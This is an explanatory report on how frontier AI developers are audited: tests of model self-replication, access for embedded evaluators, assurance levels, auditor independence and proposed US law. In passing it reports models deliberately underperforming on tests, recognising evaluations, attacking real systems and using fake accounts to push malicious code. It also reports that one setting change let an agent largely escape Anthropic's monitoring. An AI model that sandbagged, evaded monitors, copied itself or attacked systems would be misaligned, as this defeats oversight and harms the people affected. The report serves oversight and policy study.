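A test may understate a model's ability if the model refuses to take part. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 82 attempts at Palisade's task, or 15 per cent, but it refused to take part in 46 of those attempts. It succeeded in 33 per cent of the rest. Refusals result from the model's training and don't measure its skill, so a report that counted them as failures would have understated the model's ability by more than half.

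The software around a model also affects how well it performs. When open-weight models failed late in Palisade's task, it was usually because they ran out of working memory for text or a file transfer timed out. Better supporting software might fix either problem without any change to the model. When small models in Anthropic's device experiments left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. AISI warns that its results may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. An attacker with months to tune the software could do so far more carefully than an evaluator with a week.

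The model may also recognise that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*, a study with two authors from AISI. They gave 12 models a collection of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is roughly how often a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each company's series did best.

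Models that can spot a test when asked do not necessarily consider the possibility in the middle of a task, though some do so in writing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of the records from one evaluation. Li and colleagues treat such figures as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

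It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed results. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, on open-weight models that reason before answering, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers. The effect probably varies with the model and the task, which is a problem for evaluators judging a new model on a new task.

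In tests of inclination, a model may behave well because it knows someone is watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognise the test. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests by Anthropic and AISI, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two could not agree whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, since a model may decide, sometimes wrongly, that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers an incident in which Anthropic's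 models attacked real systems that they had been told were simulated.

Whether a model recognizes that its abilities are being tested matters mainly if it then deliberately underperforms. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but it had no evidence that any did so unprompted.

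### What a pass and a fail justify

A pass is easier to interpret than a failure. If a model replicates in a test, it is able to replicate under those conditions, whether or not it recognized the test or hid some of its skill. The developer should then assume that the model could copy itself if it got the opportunity, and an auditor can reasonably ask what prevents the model from getting the conditions it would need, such as an unguarded machine or access to its weights. A pass does not show that the model would try to replicate, or that it could succeed against a well-defended target.

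Testers cannot easily close the gap between tests and real-world conditions. The most realistic test would be to let a model loose on the internet and see how far it got, which no responsible laboratory would do. Uuk and colleagues suggest that strong evidence about real-world conditions may therefore be unobtainable for the most dangerous abilities. Regulators who waited for such evidence before acting might first get it from a real incident.

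A fail shows only that one version of a model, with particular software and instructions, did not succeed in a certain number of attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A fail is stronger evidence if the evaluators tried hard to get the model to succeed, examined each step and know what stopped it. It is strongest when the obstacle lies outside the model, for example because the machine holding the weights has no connection through which they could leave, since a more capable model would face the same obstacle for as long as the developer kept it in place.

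When a model fails because it lacks skill, the result can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced no working copy in the 85 attempts at Palisade's task that it did not refuse, which puts its true success rate below about 4 per cent. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its attempts.

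## What auditors may see, and how secrets are protected

An evaluator who can only send requests to a model often can't tell why it failed a replication test. They have a much better chance of finding out if they can also read the model's reasoning, run a version that doesn't refuse, and question the engineers. But a thief or a competitor would want much of the same information, so developers and auditors have to agree on who sees what, where they see it, and what they may say about it afterwards.

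### From the public product to the people who built it

Anyone can test the public product by using it. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Such testing can show what a customer, or an attacker posing as one, can get the product to do while its safeguards are working. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given selected outside testers early versions of its models. This lets them start testing before release, but does not by itself let them look inside the models.

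To find out how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, auditors need a version with most of them removed. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers nearly every request. Testing this version also keeps refusals from distorting the results, as they did in Palisade's replication tests. It is also the right version for judging the danger from stolen weights, because a thief could train the refusals away.

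A model's internals and written reasoning can help auditors understand why it did something. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors with the full text can look for signs that the model recognised a test or decided to fail it. The text may omit such thoughts, so auditors may also want the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs, or permission to train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Access to some of this material is called grey-box, and access to all of it, including the weights, is called white-box.

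A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports on an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to them to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working from a company laptop could easily look like an employee.

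Training records can reveal a problem that is no longer visible in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the institute GovAI, gives the example of a model that learns during training to pursue an aim covertly, then learns to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. Saved versions from the middle of training might still show the behaviour. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Testing only the final version could not have shown this change. Records of computing power can also reveal undisclosed training runs.

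Auditors can use governance documents and staff interviews to check whether the company does what it says. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. But staff who know evaluators are present may move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

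Evaluators can find some faults only by testing a company's live systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that an agent could largely escape monitoring by changing a single setting, which made the software misclassify its activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model would not have revealed it, and reviewing documents probably would not have either.

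### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far a reader can trust an audit without taking the developer's word. The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

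| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | What they still take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, with its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and wider company practice, including samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews across departments | That the parts they did not sample are similar, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
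| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the chips themselves and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

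Suppose a developer claims that none of its models could copy its own weights out of the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that one particular model could do this. The auditor could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and would know little about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of auditing in practice at the time and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI.

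At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, confirm that the tested model was the one in use, and compare the written rules with what staff described. This would probably expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but it might not expose a model the company trained in secret. The paper set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-3 auditor would follow training runs as they happened and check computing records to rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. When the stakes were very high, someone convinced that the company would cheat at every opportunity still would not rely on the result. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, including verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Its methods resemble those of arms control. Auditors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers.

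The paper's loose cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The two dates in 2027 were also based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, but the arrangements that followed differ considerably.

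Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices on company equipment. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves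 or their successors, from training to internal use.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller pilot by Transluce. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and may read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

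Both companies can remove material from the published reports. Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though Amodei has said it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", a broad category, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research may explain the limits of its work.

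The effect of redaction depends on what is removed. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the published review had five redactions. METR thought that disclosing the redacted material would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a later case, in which Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could make that correction only because it had access to the private version, and readers still could not check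 most of the evidence behind it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, where disclosing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But a delay with no fixed limit would let a developer release a model first and publish the warning afterwards.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. Transluce also has editorial control, but it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For those models, the agreement keeps results from the public much as a veto would. This is a serious gap because the attack on Hugging Face came from models in internal testing. The complete findings will at least go to the Safety and Security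 Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

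The US government's testing agreements are an older and narrower form of access. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among its outside testers and said that assessors of o3 had received early versions and the final release candidates. This access covers models but not the company's staff, live systems or decision records. The 2024 announcement did not specify rules for redaction, delay or veto, so outsiders can compare CAISI's agreements with the embedded pilots mainly on scope.

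These placements are judgments based on the announced terms, not official ratings. CAISI's testing fits AAL-1 at most, since it supports conclusions about a model but few about its developer. Transluce's six-week engagement also fits AAL-1, although its staff will see more than auditors usually do at that level. Apollo Research could reach AAL-2 on its one question if it gets the records it needs. METR's work at Anthropic has the best chance of reaching AAL-2 more broadly, but by early December it had run for less than two months. None reaches AAL-3, which would require several accredited auditors who have the authority to examine anything and are paid by someone other than the developer.

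### Whether access makes theft easier

Every person and computer with access to a secret is another way it could leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised an evaluator's access could copy the model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. Evaluators are also small organisations and attractive targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed would have been much worse.

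These risks are greatest when evaluators work remotely, because the developer then has to trust someone else's network. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and machines only increase the number of people with access. If 300 employees can already read a system, six evaluators increase that number by 2 per cent. The evaluators do not need to take the weights away, and a company that could not stop them from copying the weights could not stop its own staff either.

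Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because people carry them in their heads. An embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how the engineers solved a problem that a rival is stuck on. If the same organisation evaluates several developers, as METR does, each has reason to worry about what its staff might accidentally reveal elsewhere. This risk is a good reason to restrict what evaluators see and take out of the building, but a weak reason to exclude them.

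A developer might also reasonably fear that an honest internal document given to an evaluator will end up in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues point to a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

### What each protection costs in independence

Other industries have long let outsiders examine secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer that prevents copying. AI developers can give auditors similar access through on-site rooms and company laptops.

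Whoever owns the laptop can see what the evaluator does on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers monitor evaluators' activity to keep it within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot watch, because a company that knows the questions can train its next model to answer them. It is hard to do both, but one compromise would be for the developer to log which files leave the room while an outside party keeps the record of the tests.

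Evaluators who work on site also become friendly with the people they are judging. Chiodo describes auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it awkward to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Colleagues who work off site could review the embedded team's findings, but they would need to see enough of the evidence to challenge those findings.

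A developer can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, or assign different auditors to different parts of the company. This limits what any one person could leak. But it makes it more likely that nobody sees how the parts fit together, which matters because the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring arose where two systems connected.

Vetting evaluators reduces the risk of admitting a spy or someone about to join a competitor, but it also gives the developer a say in who examines it. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, since states must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them. A developer could still use this power to reject the candidate it finds most inconvenient, but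 would be less tempted to do so if it had to explain its reasons to someone outside the company.

Software could let auditors learn from material they never see. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then depend on the summary, and if the developer's own model wrote it, the audit would depend partly on the system being audited. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip, may work better. The evaluator's tests run on the developer's model inside the enclave, and neither party sees what the other put in. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

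### Access by contract and access by law

All the embedded arrangements described here depend on agreements that the developers chose to make. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This gives too little weight to what METR has already found, but it is right that Anthropic has the final say. A developer that disliked a finding could decline to renew the agreement, so an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful. Some contracts could also let the developer withdraw before anyone publishes.

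Negotiated access can also fall short even when everyone acts in good faith. After Hugging Face was attacked, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days inside OpenAI, instead of the two first planned, investigating its agents' behaviour. They obtained extra records, but could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

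If auditors had a legal right of access, a developer could not withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Disputes over documents would go to a regulator or a court, whereas Transluce can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. The law would also apply to companies that would never volunteer. At present, a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive competitors avoid, which may discourage developers that would otherwise be willing.

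American law already provides for on-site inspectors in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. An AI developer, by contrast, could send its evaluators home and keep working, and would mainly lose some goodwill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law.

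A law that gives auditors a right of access would need deadlines, a quick way to settle disputes and penalties for obstruction. Without them, a reluctant company could overwhelm auditors with documents, answer slowly or claim that all the important material was privileged. The law would also need to limit what auditors may do with the developer's secrets and punish those who leak them, because a company that must grant access can no longer protect itself by refusing to sign an agreement.

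## Who audits, by what standards, and who pays

A law giving auditors a right of access would also have to settle who they are, who chooses them and who pays them. American proposals draw on three approaches: a government agency that tests AI models itself, private auditors licensed by the government, and resident examiners who work inside the company, as federal supervisors do at the largest banks.

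### Three possible auditors

| | Government testing agency | Licensed private auditors | Resident examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The law, which names the agency | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The government |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
| Who sees the full report | The agency and the developer | The developer's board, and sometimes a regulator | The supervising agency, usually in confidence |
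| Who acts on it | The agency if it can block a release, otherwise the developer | The regulator, and customers or insurers who read a summary | The supervising agency |
| Where it is likely to fail | Too few staff to test every model in time | Auditors who need the developer's fees | Examiners who get too friendly, or whose warnings nobody enforces |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law, would assign testing to CAISI. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, it would have to test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency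 was busiest. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and CAISI has time to test 12. Eight models would then be released untested, and a developer that wanted to hide a problem could submit its model when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline. Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

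A tax-funded agency doesn't depend on developers for business, but it has its own conflicts of interest. The government both audits and buys AI. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Officials who can block a model may also do so for reasons unrelated to safety. ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". In Britain, by contrast, AISI has to rely on developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to examine models among the gaps in British law.

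Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because governments alone may lack the expertise and speed. Customers and insurers could demand audits before any law requires them. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that might be hired to do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

Khan doubts that a private market is necessary. The US government uses private assessors to check the cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might start sooner and find it easier to stay independent. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions and use more of them internally, and that a mix of government and private assessors would then be reasonable.

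Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) on 17 November. It proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. They would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would answer to the government, and the company could not end the arrangement.

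Bank supervision also shows how government oversight can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Depositors could not act on the warnings either, because banking law keeps most supervisory findings secret.

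### What ARI and Microsoft propose

ARI's August 2026 design combines all three approaches but starts with the government. One federal team would test models, and another, patterned on the Federal Reserve's standing teams at large banks, would examine how each company works. ARI wants both because each can catch problems the other misses. Testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and its developer has not responded, and examiners can find that the developer never ran the test.

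Private auditors would join later, and only for risks where a senior official had certified that enough competent firms existed. At first, a firm chosen by the developer would work alongside the government's examiners. In the last phase, each developer would have two private auditors for each kind of risk, one it picked and one the government assigned. The government would still conduct some examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the private firms' work. Only the government could impose penalties.

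ARI sells neither AI models nor audits, but it campaigns for binding rules. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and government safety standards. ARI's plan gives the government the central role, as one would expect from such a group, but the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release, in addition to testing by developers and independent assessors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt a release it considered too dangerous. According to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026), the company would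 exempt open-weight models from the testing requirement to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet.

That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. Microsoft also proposes that cloud companies check who their customers are, which might catch someone renting chips to run a dangerous model but not someone running it on their own machines.

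Microsoft has several interests at stake because it develops models, including open-weight ones, rents out computing power and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Customer checks would cost it money, but a small cloud company would probably find them harder to afford. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards already emerging in the industry, which would give it some influence over the tests. But some of its suggestions run against its commercial interest. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing perhaps "should be in a national lab" rather than at a company like his own.

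### When the audited company pays

An auditor's report can delay a product worth far more than the audit cost. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can hire a more agreeable one next time. Even without a bribe, an auditor who needs the contract renewed may give the client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. If two specialist firms shared five developers equally, each client would provide 40 per cent of a firm's audit income. Even a firm that audited all five would lose a fifth of its audit income if one left. A large accounting or consulting firm could afford to lose an AI client, but it might also sell that client other services. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all their financial ties.

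ARI would cap the share of an auditor's revenue from any one developer and adjust the cap to the size of the market. With five developers, a specialist firm could not meet a 15 per cent cap, so the government would have to set a higher one, which would give less protection.

Pooled fees are a more promising remedy. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay auditors, so a developer could no longer withhold or haggle over payment after an unwelcome finding. But an auditor would still have a reason to please the developer if it hoped to be chosen again. ARI's last phase addresses this with the second, government-assigned auditor. A marked difference between the two reports would lead to a review, and an auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. This works less well if both auditors use the same weak tests and miss the same danger.

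Rotating auditors after a set period makes it harder for them to form friendships with a developer's staff and gives someone new a chance to notice old mistakes. ARI would rotate the government's own teams as well as the private firms. But a new team may need months to understand a developer's systems, and those systems keep changing.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because auditors may go easy on former colleagues or future employers. But Khan points out that a credible government tester has to hire people from frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. A two-year wait would keep many of them out or leave their knowledge badly out of date. A milder rule could let them start at once but bar them from auditing their former employer.

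Accreditation would keep unqualified firms out of auditing if someone independent grants it. Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation organisations set up a programme with several grades of certificate. ARI proposes that only the government accredit auditors, separately for each kind of risk, so that a firm accredited to test hacking ability would need another accreditation to examine loss of control. ARI's version better guards against auditors protecting one another, but it depends on officials who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one.

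Auditors could also be liable for careless work. To encourage firms to enter the market, ARI would protect auditors from some lawsuits while the government examined the same risks. It would reduce that protection once the public depended mainly on the auditors' findings.

### What similar reforms fixed in accounting and aviation

Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. They take the idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

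Congress created the PCAOB after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so disputing Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required a change of lead partner every five years and a one-year wait before members of the audit team could take senior financial jobs at the client. The PCAOB inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine firms or bar them. A levy pays for it, so it does not have to ask the firms it inspects for money.

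The Act drove out some weak auditors. In 2011, accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after it passed, and that these firms had done worse work than those that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

The audited company still pays its auditor, although independent members of the company's board now do the hiring. In 46 per cent of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These figures overstate the average because the PCAOB picks many of the riskier audits to review, but they are high for a system more than 20 years old.

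The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects its audits, and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG then altered some of its past work before the inspectors arrived, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI developer that learned an auditor's test questions in advance could cheat in a similar way.

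In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees do certification checks for it. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing picked for this work and prohibited managers from interfering with it. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate against these employees. Government approval had not removed the pressure of working for the company they checked, and an AI auditor that gets most of its income from one developer could face similar pressure.

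### Writing a standard before the science is settled

Independent auditors still need a standard to apply, and the simplest kind is a fixed threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how regulators have used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a former US executive order required reports above 10²⁶. ARI would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model at 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

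Before training starts, a developer can calculate how much computation a model will need, which leaves little to dispute. But the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years and half that in three, which would put it below ARI's threshold with its abilities unchanged. ARI would therefore review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies to audit, but it cannot show whether a model is safe.

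A fixed test score measures the danger more directly but is much harder to define. If a law banned the release of any model that copied itself in more than 20 per cent of attempts, GPT-5.4's results in Palisade's experiments would pass or fail depending on whether the law counted refusals as failed attempts. Better supporting software could also change the result.

The second approach lets each developer write its own safety framework but sets minimum requirements for its contents. Under ARI's plan, the framework would have to explain how the developer tests for each kind of risk, why those tests are good enough, what results would make the developer act, and when the developer would tell the government. Regulators would raise the minimum as knowledge improved. This approach gives regulators requirements to enforce before anyone agrees on the best test, and lets developers try different methods.

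Audit standards can build on existing company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds shared components, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. But common practice may not be good enough. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on California's law, and said it did not believe the result "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

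ARI proposes that regulators use their own judgement and not simply copy what most companies do. The minimum standard could never fall below the level of safety already reached. Technical rules could be relaxed if safety research justified it, but the public's margin of safety could not shrink. That is a sensible aim, but regulators would have to measure the margin, and nobody yet knows how to do that for loss of control.

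Kelly's framework takes a third approach, a graded hazard scale. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps to set, match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles, from harmless microbes at level 1 to viruses such as Ebola at level 4. The Department of Energy similarly sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Under Kelly's plan, federal agencies would agree on levels for AI and the safeguards each level required, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. China is also working on grading, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, its cybersecurity standards committee, has an appendix on grading principles.

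A scale lets precautions increase with the danger, whereas a single threshold treats a model just below it as harmless. A scale also makes different companies' results comparable. The comparison with germs and nuclear material is imperfect because inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a known virus behaves in broadly familiar ways. An AI model's hazard can change when someone gives it a new tool, and the model may perform differently when it recognises a test. Regulators would have to grade the model together with its tools and permissions, and grade it again when those changed.

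A standard can deal with this much uncertainty by stating what happens when the evidence is unclear. For replication, it might treat any model that has installed a working copy of itself on an unprotected machine as able to replicate, whatever its other scores. The developer would then have to keep the weights on machines that cannot transfer large amounts of data to the outside, until it could show that another safeguard worked equally well. An auditor can check the network even though nobody can precisely measure how likely the model is to escape. The rule would sometimes restrict harmless models, and regulators would need to set a date for reviewing it.

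### Methods and auditors that do not exist yet

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's plan is that it presents a sequence of things to build as a list of duties. Audits need qualified auditors, someone has to certify those auditors, and the certifier needs agreed tests. There are no accepted measures for loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), two of the main risks the plan is meant to address. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

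Khan wrote five months before Kelly's framework appeared, but the criticism applies to it too. Agencies could probably publish a hazard scale in six months, though a scale for loss of control would at first be little more than informed guesswork. Khan also worries about who would write the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop them with the companies, using measurements the companies supply. If the companies in effect decide what counts as dangerous, even a neutral law will reflect their preferences. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

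The government has few testers for the work these plans would give them. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Khan reads a draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as implying about $100 million a year. Computing power would take a fairly small part of that, because testing a model requires far less computing than training one. The harder problems are hiring experts whom AI companies pay more and building secure computer systems for tests that use classified information.

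The UK's AISI started with more money. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by that December it had tested more than 30 models in just over two years. Most of those tests examined what a model could do, which is only part of an audit.

No US agency accredits private auditors, so there is no official count of qualified ones. ARI says there is no healthy market for their work. By early December, six outside organisations had evaluation roles at Anthropic or OpenAI, but none had agreed to audit a whole company.

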